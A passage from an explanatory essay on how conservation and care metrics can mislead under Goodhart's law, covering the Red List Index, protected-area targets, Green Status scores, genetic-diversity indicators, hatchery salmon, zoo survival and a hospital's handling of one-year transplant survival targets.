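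The global index is the average of separate indices for mammals, birds, amphibians, reef-building corals and cycads (palm-like plants). The 340 cycads therefore count as much as the 11,147 birds, so moving one cycad to the next lower-risk category raises the global index about 33 times as much as doing the same for one bird. A steward who wanted to raise the index would look for cycads close to qualifying for a lower-risk category and ignore species that could decline a long way without moving to a higher-risk one.

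Assessors also have some discretion when the data are uncertain. They can record a range of plausible categories and choose one according to how cautious they want to be. This is sensible, but an assessor under pressure to show progress could choose the lower-risk category each time without inventing any data. Both possibilities are inferences from the rules, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone raising the index in either way.

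*Green Plants in the Red*, an assessment of about 4,000 randomly chosen plant species, discusses Goodhart's law. Conservationists could protect only the sampled species, and the index would rise while other plants continued to decline. The botanists consider this unlikely because their sample is large and covers many regions and types of plant. They add that 59 percent of the threatened species in the sample qualified under criterion B, usually because their habitat was shrinking or deteriorating, so measures to help one species will often help its neighbours. This argument is convincing for plants that need more forest, but less so for animals that a steward can rescue individually by feeding or breeding them.

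Management can raise the index. Butchart and colleagues report that better fisheries management reversed the decline in the indices for tunas and billfishes, while the index for sharks, which fisheries manage less well, kept falling.

The evidence is better for the opposite incentive, to press for keeping a species in a high-risk category. Several conservation funds give priority to threatened species, so an organisation may lose money when the animal it protects recovers. SPNL's *Why is it controversial to declare a species less threatened?* describes the resulting temptation.

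The snow leopard shows how hard it is to tell whether funding has influenced an organisation's position on a species' category, since an organisation with a financial interest in the category may also have good scientific reasons for defending it. When IUCN moved the snow leopard from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2017, the Snow Leopard Trust's *Statement on IUCN Red List Status Change of the Snow Leopard* opposed the decision, citing both the science and the possible consequences. Other critics pointed out that surveyors had adequately covered only 2 percent of the animal's range. Panthera's interview *The Snow Leopard's Shift from "Endangered" to "Vulnerable"* accepted that some funders support only Endangered or Critically Endangered species, but argued that it would be unethical to let this influence an assessment.

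Critics also had good reason to object to the red-crowned crane's 2021 downlisting from Endangered to Vulnerable. According to Lin and colleagues, the category changed largely because the Japanese population had grown, helped by food that people put out. The Chinese population had fallen by more than 90 percent in recent decades. A single category for the whole species conceals this decline, just as a single average concealed the opposite fortunes of black rhinos in Tanzania and Botswana.

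Nobody has shown how much a species' risk category affects its funding. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 14,600 conservation projects in which non-threatened species made up less than a quarter of the species covered but received over a third of the funding. They found hardly any research on what happens to a species' funding after downlisting.

Governments with a target to meet would prefer species to be listed in lower-risk categories, while some organisations that depend on threatened species would prefer higher ones. These opposing interests may make the Red List harder to bias than the tiger census at Sariska, where everyone involved had a reason to want a high count.

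### Rewarding area instead of avoided loss

Targets for protected areas show more clearly how a number can divert conservation from its purpose. Governments agreed to protect 17 percent of land and 10 percent of the sea by 2020. The target also required protected areas to be well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems, but the percentages were much easier to measure. Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that governments concentrated on the percentages and had an incentive to choose large areas that nobody else wanted.

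Suppose a country can protect either 10,000 square kilometres of desert or 500 square kilometres of forest. Without protection, farmers and miners would destroy 1 percent of the desert and 80 percent of the forest. Protecting the desert would save 100 square kilometres of habitat, and protecting the forest would save 400. But protecting the desert would add 20 times as much to the protected area, and it would probably be cheaper because there is little profit to give up.

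Barnes and colleagues report that in the decade before their paper, coverage of different ecosystems improved no more than it would have if governments had placed protected areas at random. Only 30 percent of marine protected areas had the capacity for effective management. Barnes and colleagues also warn that pressure to do more may disappear once a country reaches its target percentage. This shows that the area protected was a poor guide to how much wildlife the protection saved. The target did make governments protect more land and sea, so it doesn't follow that having no target would have been better.

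Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021) propose in *The mismeasure of conservation* that conservation be measured by its impact, meaning the loss that protection avoids plus the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without it. They found that the targets under negotiation for the years after 2020 relied overwhelmingly on poor indicators of impact. The 2022 framework again includes an area target, of 30 percent by 2030.

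Measuring impact requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the wards without the steward. Butchart and colleagues describe one for 17 species that the Durrell Wildlife Conservation Trust worked to save. The Red List Index for these species rose by 67 percent between 1988 and 2012. Researchers estimated that it would have fallen by 23 percent if the trust's work had stopped in 1988 and the threats had continued.

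### The Green Status of Species

The Red List was designed to measure a species' current risk of extinction, so a species that lost most of its range 200 years ago but has been stable since can be Least Concern. The list also can't show whether a species is safe only because people continually protect it. Until 2022 assessors could list such species as Near Threatened, but IUCN ended that practice because species in any category may depend on conservation.

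IUCN therefore developed a second system, the Green Status of Species. In its guidelines, IUCN (2020) defines a species as fully recovered if it is viable and ecologically functional in every part of its range. That range includes places the species has lost. Assessors reconstruct it as it was before people had a major impact, normally in 1750, divide it into parts called spatial units, and choose one of four states for each:

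- **Absent (0 points):** the species no longer lives there in the wild.
- **Present (3 points):** it survives but is threatened, or is Near Threatened and declining.
- **Viable (6 points):** it is Least Concern, or Near Threatened and not declining.
- **Functional (9 points):** there are enough individuals, of the right ages and sizes, to play the species' usual part in the ecosystem.

American bison graze and wallow, which creates a more varied landscape that other species depend on. A population can be large and still not perform its ecological role. If loggers remove all the oldest trees of a species, for instance, the species may be in no danger of extinction but no longer provide holes for nesting animals.

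The formula gives a percentage of full recovery:

Green Score = (sum of points) ÷ (9 × number of spatial units) × 100

Assessors calculate the score for the present and for several hypothetical situations. The table shows these scores for an invented antelope that once lived in four regions, so the maximum is 36 points.

| Situation | North | East | South | West | Points | Green Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
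| Now | Viable | Present | Present | Absent | 12 | 33% |
| Now, if nobody had ever protected it | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | 3 | 8% |
| In 10 years, if all conservation stops today | Present | Present | Present | Absent | 9 | 25% |
| In 10 years, with current and planned conservation | Viable | Viable | Present | Present | 18 | 50% |
| In 100 years, with the best plausible conservation | Functional | Functional | Viable | Present | 27 | 75% |

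Four measures of conservation's effect come from subtracting one score from another. If the antelope's score would stay at 33 percent under present conditions, they are:

- **Conservation legacy, 25 points (33 − 8):** what past conservation has achieved.
- **Conservation dependence, 8 points (33 − 25):** what the species would lose within ten years if conservation stopped.
- **Conservation gain, 17 points (50 − 33):** what current and planned work should add within ten years.
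- **Recovery potential, 42 points (75 − 33):** the largest plausible long-term improvement.

The antelope's dependence is low even though past protection helped it a great deal. This can easily happen because dependence covers only the next ten years, and a population may take longer to collapse. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a species could survive without protection, and the same caution would apply to a similar test for people in a steward's care.

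Legacy can be high even when a species is doing badly. Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *A global indicator of species recovery*, averaged the scores of 165 species and found a fall from 64 percent in 1950 to 45 percent in 2020. They estimated that without conservation the average would have fallen further, to 30 percent. They expected the average in 2030 to be 57 percent with continued and planned conservation and 26 percent without any. The species were not a representative sample, so these figures don't describe wildlife in general.

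Grace, Milner-Gulland and colleagues tried a draft of the system on 181 species in *Testing a global standard for quantifying species recovery and assessing conservation impact*. They judged 59 percent to be largely or critically depleted. Species at greater risk of extinction tended to have lower recovery scores, but there were many exceptions. Extinction risk did not predict legacy, dependence or gain. The Green Status therefore gives a steward information that the Red List category does not.

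Only 1.7 percent of the species scored zero on all four measures. Grace and colleagues conclude that conservation has helped, or will help, the vast majority. The evidence that it has helped is stronger than the evidence that it will, because two of the measures depend on forecasts that conservation work will succeed, and recovery potential assumes the best plausible effort.

### Where the score depends on judgement

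Assessors can choose a baseline anywhere from 1500 to 1950. IUCN recommends 1500 for places that already had dense human populations by then, including China, Japan and much of Europe. An early date avoids treating an already depleted range as normal, but the records are poorer. The choice can also change the score considerably. If the antelope had lived in four more regions in 1500 and had vanished from all of them by 1750, the earlier baseline would lower its score from 33 to 17 percent. The right date depends partly on how much of the past a steward thinks it should try to restore, and no biological fact determines it.

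The score also depends on how assessors divide the range. Merging the antelope's empty western region with the viable northern one, and calling the combined unit viable, would raise the score from 33 to 44 percent without any change in the animals. IUCN warns that using too few units can make a species look healthier than it is. If assessors later redraw the units, they must also recalculate the earlier scores so that the new boundaries don't create a false improvement.

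The default points can also hide progress. If a species has only one spatial unit and improves from Critically Endangered to Vulnerable, it stays in the Present state, so its conservation gain is zero. IUCN offers finer weights that give a gain of 20 percent in this case.

Function is probably the hardest part to judge. Where a species' role fades gradually as its numbers fall, IUCN says to treat the population as non-functional if it is too sparse for another species to survive in the long term. Few ecologists know enough about both species to say when that happens. The Green Status corrects some faults of the Red List by adding this judgement of function, but assessors may use proxies to make it.

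The counterfactuals are uncertain as well, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the antelope without conservation. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* describes these estimates as somewhat subjective and notes that experts make them after the event. Conservationists who assess their own work could exaggerate its legacy by overestimating how badly the species would have fared without it. In 2025 Akçakaya and colleagues counted only 115 published Green Status assessments, less than 0.1 percent of the number of species on the Red List.

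### When animals survive but their culture does not

The Green Score has no separate term for what animals learn from one another. This could matter for species such as the regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird whose young males learn their songs from older males. Only a few hundred of the birds remain in the wild, so thinly spread that some young males may rarely hear an adult of their own species.

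In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) found that 27 percent of wild male regent honeyeaters sang songs that differed from the usual song of their region. Twelve percent sang only imitations of other species, and these males lived where regent honeyeaters were especially sparse. Males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate or nest, although the study could not prove that the songs were the reason.

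In a population count, a male regent honeyeater that sings like another species counts the same as one that sings its own species' song. The count was not misleading overall in this case, because the population and its song declined together and the species was already Critically Endangered. But captive-bred birds sang differently from all the wild ones, so a steward could release enough of them to improve the species' Red List category without bringing back the song.

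## Genetic diversity as an indicator

A rising count can hide a loss of genetic diversity, the variety of gene versions within a population or species. Conservationists value this diversity for two reasons. When relatives breed, their young are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene version from both parents, which tends to make them less healthy and less fertile. Biologists call this inbreeding depression. A population with little diversity is also less able to adapt through natural selection when a new disease arrives or the climate changes.

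### Effective population size

Animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Heterozygosity is the share of an individual's genome where the two copies differ, and biologists usually average it over a population.

Populations lose heterozygosity by chance. In an idealized population of N animals that mate at random and have the same chance of reproducing, each new generation draws its copies of each gene from the 2N copies in the one before. Any two of the new copies have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same old copy, in which case they are identical. Heterozygosity therefore falls by an average of 1/(2N) per generation. Kardos, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *The crucial role of genome-wide genetic variation in conservation*, point out that inbreeding rises at the same rate.

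In real populations a few males may father most of the young, and numbers go up and down. The effective population size, written Ne, is the size of the idealized population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. The heterozygosity after t generations is then:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

| Effective population size | Loss per generation | Left after 20 generations | Left after 100 generations |
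|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

For an animal with a generation length of five years, 20 generations is a century. The formula leaves out mutation and immigration, which add diversity, and natural selection, which can increase or reduce it.

The effective size is usually well below the head count. If 10 males and 90 females breed, the standard formula gives 4 × 10 × 90 ÷ (10 + 90), or 36, because the 10 males supply half of the next generation's genes. Bad years also affect diversity more than good ones. If a population's effective size is 500, 500 and 50 in three successive generations, the average is 350, but the population loses diversity about as fast as one that stays at 125. Its numbers can recover from a crash within a few years, but lost gene versions come back only through mutation or immigration.

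### The global framework's indicator

The governments that adopted the Kunming–Montreal framework in 2022 promised to maintain genetic diversity within species. To measure progress, they must report the share of each species' populations that have an effective size above 500. The threshold comes from the 50/500 rule. As *Empowering Regional Conservation* summarises it, an effective size above 50 limits inbreeding in the short term, and one above 500 lets a population adapt in the future. Some geneticists argue for raising the 500 threshold to 1,000.

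Few populations have had their DNA sampled. Without DNA data, assessors can estimate the effective size as a tenth of the number of mature individuals, so in practice the threshold effective size of 500 often becomes 5,000 adults. The head count is then a proxy for effective size, which is a proxy for how much genetic diversity the population will keep.

*Multinational evaluation of genetic diversity indicators for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (Mastretta-Yanes, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports the first multi-country trial of these indicators. Teams in nine countries assessed 919 species and subspecies with 5,271 populations. Only 6 percent of the populations had an effective size estimated from DNA. For about half, the teams had only a range or a rough description of the number of animals. If a source described a population as considerably larger than 5,000,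 the teams entered its size as 10,000.

Of the populations with usable data, 84 percent fell below the threshold. In 58 percent of the species and subspecies, every population fell below it. Even some species that the Red List classes as Least Concern had low values, so the indicator gives a steward different information from the Red List category.

The rule of a tenth held up fairly well. Mastretta-Yanes and colleagues describe it as a cautious minimum that covers 95 percent of plant species and 77 percent of animal species. When they assumed a fifth or three tenths instead, most species still had no population above the threshold. Using the true ratio for the 12 species where they knew it changed the result only for the Cape buffalo, which was doing better than estimated. Twelve species is a small sample, though, and the rule could be too generous for the remaining 23 percent of animal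 species.

The indicator can also rise when wildlife is doing worse. Suppose a species has one population above the threshold and three below it, which gives a score of 0.25. If the three small populations die out, the score rises to 1. The average health of right whales could likewise improve when sick whales died. Mastretta-Yanes and colleagues therefore want governments to adjust for lost populations or to also report a second, optional indicator, the share of a species' original populations that still exist. In their trial, 41 percent of the species and subspecies with enough data had lost at least a tenth of their populations, typically over the past 50 to 200 years.

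The score also depends on where assessors draw the boundaries between populations. Two populations of 3,000 adults each have an estimated effective size of 300, so both fail. An assessor who treats them as one population of 6,000 gets an effective size of 600, and the score goes from 0 to 1. Honest assessors can disagree about this. In the trial, teams that defined populations by genetic similarity tended to find fewer, larger ones, and their scores were higher.

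A government could exploit either weakness to improve its score, although there seems to be no documented case of this. Governments have had little time to do so. According to *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (Affinito, Butchart and colleagues, 2025), the first national reports to use the framework's indicators were due in February 2026.

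### Measured losses

Geneticists have also measured diversity directly by sampling the same populations more than once. Shaw, Farquharson and colleagues (2025), in *Global meta-analysis shows action is needed to halt genetic diversity loss*, searched 80,271 records and found 882 usable studies covering 628 species. They expressed each change in standard deviations so they could combine studies that had measured diversity in different ways.

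Diversity fell by 0.11 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.15. The loss was 0.43 in birds and 0.25 in mammals. Insects, ray-finned fishes and dicotyledons (a large group of flowering plants) showed no significant average change. The effects are small, but half of the studies covered six years or less, and the formula predicts a slow decline even in populations that are far too small.

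A population can keep losing genetic diversity long after it stops shrinking. *Large future genetic diversity losses are predicted from conservation indicators* describes a model calibrated with genome data from 29 species. The model predicts that diversity will keep declining even where governments protect the remaining habitat.

Shaw and colleagues also compared conservation measures. Populations with legal protection alone lost about as much diversity as those with none. Only adding animals to an existing population was associated with a significant rise in diversity, and there was no clear rise in threatened species. Breeding programmes were associated with a loss, but they may not have caused it, since conservationists usually start them for populations already in trouble.

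### Does diversity predict survival?

Most of the diversity geneticists measure is neutral, meaning it has no known effect on survival or reproduction. Teixeira and Huber (2020), in *Dismantling a dogma*, argue that neutral diversity is therefore a poor guide to a population's prospects. The Sumatran orangutan has nearly twice the neutral diversity of humans, yet it is Critically Endangered because people are cutting down its forests. Koalas in South Australia have very low diversity but are so numerous that some are starving, while the more diverse koalas of New South Wales and Queensland are under severe threat.

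Teixeira and Huber use statistics as well as examples to question genetic diversity as an indicator. Across mammals, heterozygosity is only weakly related to Red List status. Within animal populations, it explains on average about 1 percent of the differences in individuals' survival and reproduction. Foxes on San Nicolas Island, off California, have almost no genetic variation and no apparent genetic disease. Steelhead trout from California adapted to life in Lake Michigan even though very few fish founded the population. In Teixeira and Huber's simulations, fitness fell severely only when a population stayed below about 1,000 for a very long time. They would rather conserve particular variants known to matter, such as those in immune genes.

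Kardos and colleagues reply that the theory predicts what is seen in the orangutans. Loggers can destroy most of a population within a generation or two, but its genetic diversity declines over many generations. The foxes illustrate what the biologist Michael Soulé called the "fallacy of the accident". Biologists can study the populations that survived a crash with little diversity, but not those that died out, so low diversity looks safer than it is.

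They also found that Teixeira and Huber had simulated harmful mutations at a rate 92 times lower than the best estimate for fruit flies, and had left out the most harmful ones. The simulated animals therefore suffered much less from inbreeding than real animals do.

Field evidence also supports Kardos and colleagues. Alpine ibex populations with less diversity have grown more slowly, and bringing new animals into small, inbred populations has nearly always increased their growth. *Genomic variation predicts adaptive evolutionary responses better than population bottleneck history* describes a laboratory experiment in which 37 of 122 inbred lines of fruit flies died out within ten generations, while all ten outbred lines survived. The lines that died out had less diversity than the inbred lines that survived.

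Nobody knows which genes will be useful in future conditions, so a steward can't reliably protect only the useful ones. Breeding animals for a few known variants can also speed up the loss of other variants.

Later work mostly supports Kardos and colleagues, but it also shows why there are counterexamples. DiLeo, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Demography and environment modulate the effects of genetic diversity on extinction risk*, studied thousands of butterflies in hundreds of local populations and found a strong link between diversity and extinction, though it depended on circumstances. The vaquita, a Mexican porpoise, has low diversity because it has always been rare. Wolpert, writing for the University of California, reports that the species has a very high chance of recovery if gillnet fishing ends immediately.

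Comparing genetic diversity between species is a poor way for a steward to decide which needs help first, because it doesn't measure threats such as the fishing nets that kill vaquitas or the loss of orangutans' forest. A fall in diversity within one species is more informative, because it suggests that the population has been too small for some time and that inbreeding is increasing.

Raising heterozygosity, the share of animals with two different versions of a gene, is not always an improvement. Suppose every animal in one valley carries only version A of a gene, and every animal in the next valley carries only version B. Heterozygosity for this gene is zero in both valleys. If a steward mixes the two populations in equal numbers and they breed at random, it rises to 50 percent among their young, although the species has gained no new gene versions. If A suited one valley and B the other,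 many of the young will be worse adapted to where they live.

A male wolf from the mainland joined the small, inbred population on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. According to Kardos and colleagues, he fathered so many pups that inbreeding became severe again within two generations and the population collapsed. They consider the case unusual because managers normally bring in several animals.

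### Hatchery salmon

Salmon hatcheries add huge numbers of fish. Pacific salmon hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and return to spawn, and most wild ones die young. Hatchery workers fertilise the eggs and feed the young in tanks until they are ready for release, so each pair of parents leaves far more survivors. More fish return, which is what commercial fishers want.

The effective size can fall at the same time. Ryman and Laikre worked out the mathematics in 1991:

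1/Ne = x²/(effective number of hatchery parents) + (1 − x)²/(effective number of wild parents)

Suppose a river has 5,000 wild adult fish with an effective population size of 500. A hatchery breeds from 20 fish and produces as many returning adults as the river does, so the count doubles to 10,000. The effective size falls to about 77, because half of the fish descend from only 20 parents. An assessor who assumed that the effective size was still a tenth of the count would estimate it at 1,000.

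Hatcheries also change which fish survive and reproduce. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2007), in *Genetic effects of captive breeding cause a rapid, cumulative fitness decline in the wild*, studied steelhead, close relatives of salmon, in Oregon's Hood River. They used DNA to match returning adults to their parents and count the offspring each released fish had left in the wild. To separate inheritance from upbringing, they compared hatchery-raised fish that had two wild parents with hatchery-raised fish that had one hatchery-reared parent. They estimated that each generation in captivity reduced later reproductive success in the wild by about 40 percent. At that rate, reproductive success would fall to 36 percent of its original level after two generations.

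In 2012, Christie, Marine and colleagues found a likely reason in the same river. Among the wild fish that the hatchery used as parents, those that did best in captivity had offspring that did worst in the wild. Natural selection in the hatchery had favoured fish suited to living there, a process biologists call adaptation to captivity.

Before hatcheries, a large run was good evidence that a river was producing plenty of fish. Hatcheries broke that connection, which makes this a causal case of Goodhart's law. A hatchery may still be the best option for a population that is about to disappear, but the count won't show whether the fish could survive without it.

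American courts had to consider which fish to count. In 1998 the federal fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, listed Oregon coast coho salmon as threatened under the Endangered Species Act. The agency had decided that nine hatchery stocks belonged to the same distinct population as the wild fish, but it protected only the wild ones because it wanted to limit the regulatory burden and read the Act as meant to protect animals in their natural ecosystems.

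In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), Judge Michael Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon set aside the listing of Oregon Coast coho salmon. The Endangered Species Act doesn't allow NOAA Fisheries to list anything smaller than a distinct population, so once the agency had included hatchery fish in the population, it could not leave them out of the listing. The agency stressed that the judge had not told it how to weigh hatchery fish when estimating extinction risk, and he had not ruled that they were as good as wild ones.

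Many people hoped or feared that he had. Barnard, in *Ruling could open fight over salmon*, reported that the plaintiffs and Indian tribes wanted hatchery fish to supplement wild runs so that people could catch them, while environmentalists wanted to keep restoring native runs and habitat. *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans and the Meaning of "Species"*, by Lewallen and plaintiffs' lawyer Brooks, makes the case for counting hatchery fish. It opens with the 417,000 spring Chinook salmon that returned to the Columbia River in 2001, far above the previous record of 280,400. That total doesn't show how many of the fish had hatched in the wild, or whether the wild runs could sustain themselves.

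The agency replaced its policy in 2005. It now includes closely related hatchery fish in a population and lists the whole population or none of it. But it judges the risk of extinction by how the hatchery fish affect abundance, productivity, geographic spread and genetic diversity. More hatchery fish can therefore increase abundance without making the population safe.

Opponents went back to court, where the Pacific Legal Foundation argued that the agency had to ignore the differences between hatchery and wild salmon and count all the fish, according to Earthjustice's *Judge Upholds Endangered Species Protections for Wild Salmon*. Earthjustice was campaigning for the wild salmon, so it is not a neutral source. Judge Hogan rejected the challenge in 2007. The agency listed the Oregon coast coho as threatened again in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld the hatchery policy in a separate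 case in 2009.

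## Survival and quality of life in zoos, hospitals and orphanages

Most salmon that a hatchery releases die at sea, but its managers can still call the year a success if enough fish come back. Zookeepers, doctors and the staff of children's homes look after particular individuals, so they can't discount individual deaths this way. Survival is an attractive measure of their work because it is easy to record, hard to dispute and tends to fall when wards are hungry, ill or neglected, but a steward can keep a person or animal alive without improving their life.

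### Why zoo elephants died young

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared female elephants in European zoos with African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and Asian elephants working in the Burmese timber industry, both well-provisioned populations. African females born in zoos lived for a median of 16.9 years. In Amboseli the median was 56 years, or 36 counting elephants killed by people. For Asian females born in captivity, the median was 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the timber camps. In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42 percent chance of producing a calf that survived to age one, compared with 83 percent in the camps.

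The median for African zoo elephants is imprecise because so many were still alive that the researchers could not calculate its upper limit. But in 2005, the last year of the data, adult African females in zoos were still dying at 2.8 times the natural rate in Amboseli.

Survival records also helped locate the problem. Among Asian elephants in zoos, adults born there died younger than adults caught in the wild, which had typically arrived at age three or four. Both groups spent their adult lives in zoos, so Clubb and colleagues concluded that the extra risk arose before birth or in early infancy. Moving an elephant to another zoo also raised its risk of death for about four years. The researchers suggest stress, obesity or both as the likely causes.

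Short lifespans were a useful warning sign in this case. A zoo elephant has regular food, a vet and no poachers, so if it dies young, something about its life in the zoo probably harmed it.

### Why a longer life settles little

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84 percent lived longer in zoos. The gains were largest in species that breed fast and die young in the wild, often killed by predators. Species that mature slowly and have few predators, as elephants do, gained less or even lost a little, so the two studies are compatible.

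Tidière and colleagues defined longevity as the age by which 90 percent of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Deaths in the first year don't affect this figure, so it would stay the same even if a species lost twice as many infants in zoos, as Asian elephants did. The data for long-lived species come from animals born decades ago, and zoos may have improved since then.

Some zoos have clearly improved their animals' survival. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that females of four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins, now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Before 1990, all of them except polar bears had about the same life expectancy in zoos as in the wild. This rise over time is better evidence of good care than the comparison with the wild, because zoo animals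 were already safe from predators before 1990.

Protection from predators and starvation lengthens an animal's life whether or not it enjoys the extra years. Tidière and colleagues found that every carnivore species they studied lived longer in zoos than in the wild, but they note that carnivores are especially prone to abnormal behaviour in zoos. Longer survival can even accompany worse physical condition. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports a median survival age of almost 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, but the zoo birds were biologically older than wild birds of the same calendar age, judging by chemical marks on their DNA that change with age.

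Longevity does not measure how good an animal's years are. Suppose researchers could score an animal's welfare each year, with 0 for a year that is neither good nor bad for it. An antelope that lived 8 years in the wild at an average of +3 would have a lifetime total of 24. If it instead lived 16 years in a zoo at an average of +1, its total would be 16, a third lower even though it lived twice as long. At an average of −1, the total would be −16, and each extra year would lower it further. Nobody has such a scale, and some philosophers doubt that the value of a life is a sum of its years. But if quality matters at all, doubling the length of a life could be good or bad for the animal.

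Tidière and colleagues say that their comparison is not a "conclusive ethical judgment" on zoos. It measures survival accurately, but survival is the wrong measure for judging whether zoos are ethical.

### The Five Domains

Animal welfare scientists use the Five Domains model to assess the parts of welfare that survival doesn't measure. According to *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, Mellor and Reid proposed it about thirty years ago to judge how much harm an experiment would do to research animals. *Introducing the Mellorater* lists six revisions between 2001 and 2020, and people now use the model for animals of all kinds.

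| Domain | What it covers | Example from zoo elephants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nutrition | Food and water | Obesity |
| 2. Physical environment | Space, temperature, noise, bedding | A hard floor |
| 3. Health | Disease, injury, fitness | Lameness, tuberculosis |
| 4. Behavioural interactions | What the animal can do with its surroundings, other animals and people | Separation from its mother |
| 5. Mental state | What the animal feels as a result | Fear, boredom, pleasure |

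Assessors use the first four domains to infer the fifth, the animal's welfare. *Two Domains to Five* calls the first three "survival-related". Longevity should therefore reflect severe failures of feeding, housing or medicine, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the animal has company or anything to do. The model originally assessed only harm. *Fish welfare in a changing world* explains that later versions also assess pleasant experiences and whether the animal can pursue its own goals.

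About 60 percent of zoo elephants perform stereotypies, which are repetitive movements with no obvious purpose, such as swaying. Stereotypies are probably the best sign that the elephants' welfare has been poor, because low birth rates and early deaths have more alternative explanations. A steward who tracked only longevity would miss this sign in any species that lives long in captivity.

The model has weaknesses too. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so two assessors looking at the same enclosure may infer different mental states. The model is also based on hedonism, the philosophical view that welfare consists entirely of feelings. Someone who thinks that freedom or natural behaviour is good for an animal in itself, even if the animal doesn't miss it, would want to count it separately.

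### Trading individuals for populations

Zoos keep insurance populations of endangered species, and what helps the population sometimes harms individual animals. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. Other owners offered to take him, but the zoo argued that he would take up space that a genetically more valuable giraffe could use. Killing him may have helped the programme preserve genetic diversity.

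Supporters of compassionate conservation reject such trades. The movement's leading advocates, including the biologists Marc Bekoff, Daniel Ramp and Arian Wallach, hold that conservationists should first do no harm, and that every wild animal matters as an individual, whether rare or common, native or introduced. The fiercest arguments are about introduced predators. Foxes and cats have helped wipe out many of Australia's native mammal species, and governments shoot and poison foxes and cats to protect the species that are left. Wallach and her colleagues argue that the killing is wrong and often fails, and that dingoes would control foxes and cats if people stopped persecuting the dingoes.

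Critics such as the ecologist Matt Hayward reply that refusing to kill foxes condemns the animals the foxes eat. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, introduced mice gnaw at living albatross chicks over several nights until the chicks die. Sparing the mice harms the chicks, and a steward can't use "do no harm" to decide what to do when every option, including inaction, harms some animal.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a steward is as responsible for deaths it allows as for deaths it causes. If it is, concern for individuals may favour killing the mice. If it isn't, the steward may have to let a species die out. Some welfare scientists take a middle position, that conservationists may kill but must give weight to suffering and choose the least painful method. The critics have the better argument on Gough Island, where there are no dingoes to control the mice, but this doesn't justify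 every cull. An albatross count would rise by the same amount whether the mice died quickly or slowly, so it gives a steward no reason to choose the kinder method.

### A one-year survival target

American regulators made survival a target for organ transplants in 2007. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, began to penalise hospitals if too many patients died within a year of a transplant. Ng (2024), in *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, gives the test for kidneys:

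death ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

CMS flagged a transplant centre if its ratio of actual to expected deaths was above 1.5 and the excess was unlikely to be chance. A centre with four expected deaths and seven actual ones would have a ratio of 1.75. Statisticians calculated the expected deaths from the condition of the patients and organs, so that taking difficult cases would not count against a centre. A centre that CMS flagged repeatedly could lose Medicare funding, which most programmes need to stay open. The ratio did not include patients who died on the waiting list without a transplant.

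ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* reports that six of the 38 patients who received heart transplants at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in 2018 died within twelve months. The hospital's survival rate was therefore 84.2 percent, when the national rate was about 91.5 percent. A seventh death would lower the hospital's rate to 81.6 percent.

The likely seventh was Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran who never woke up after his transplant in September 2018. His doctors believed he never would. In a recording from April 2019, the programme's director told colleagues they "need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", the date of the next national report on survival rates. He also advised them not to offer the family comfort care until September, a year after the operation. He called this "very unethical", but argued that closing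 the programme would lead to the deaths of future patients. Compassionate conservationists object to the same kind of trade, and Young's family had no say in this one.

ProPublica found that the one-year date appeared to influence the care of at least four patients. According to one man's medical record, he would stay in hospital "to hit his one year anniversary", although staff said he had no medical need to be there. The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions could be misleading out of context.

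Federal investigators followed up the reporting and found that the hospital had repeatedly failed to carry out its own recommendations after operations went wrong, according to ProPublica's *Federal Regulators Newark Beth Israel Put Patients in Immediate Jeopardy*. Three heart patients, apparently including Young, suffered brain damage within seven months. Internal reports after the first two cases had called for a review of the blood pressure monitoring equipment, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had done one. They also found no evidence that doctors had told Young's family how poor his prognosis was. The hospital disputed the "immediate jeopardy" finding and said it had kept the family informed, but it agreed to make changes. Young died in September 2022 without regaining consciousness, and ProPublica later reported that his sister had sued for malpractice.

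The survival rate was a useful indicator at first, because it fell when the programme was making dangerous mistakes. The threat of a penalty then gave doctors a reason to raise the rate itself, which made it unreliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. For Young it also measured the wrong thing, because it counted him as a success in the same way as a patient who had gone home.

Newark's conduct seems to have been unusual. If hospitals routinely kept dying patients alive until the one-year anniversary of their transplants, deaths would jump just afterwards. National data show no such jump for hearts or livers. After lung transplants, 0.76 percent of patients died in the twelfth month and 1.14 percent in the thirteenth. That rise is suspicious but could have other causes.

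#### Choosing patients and organs

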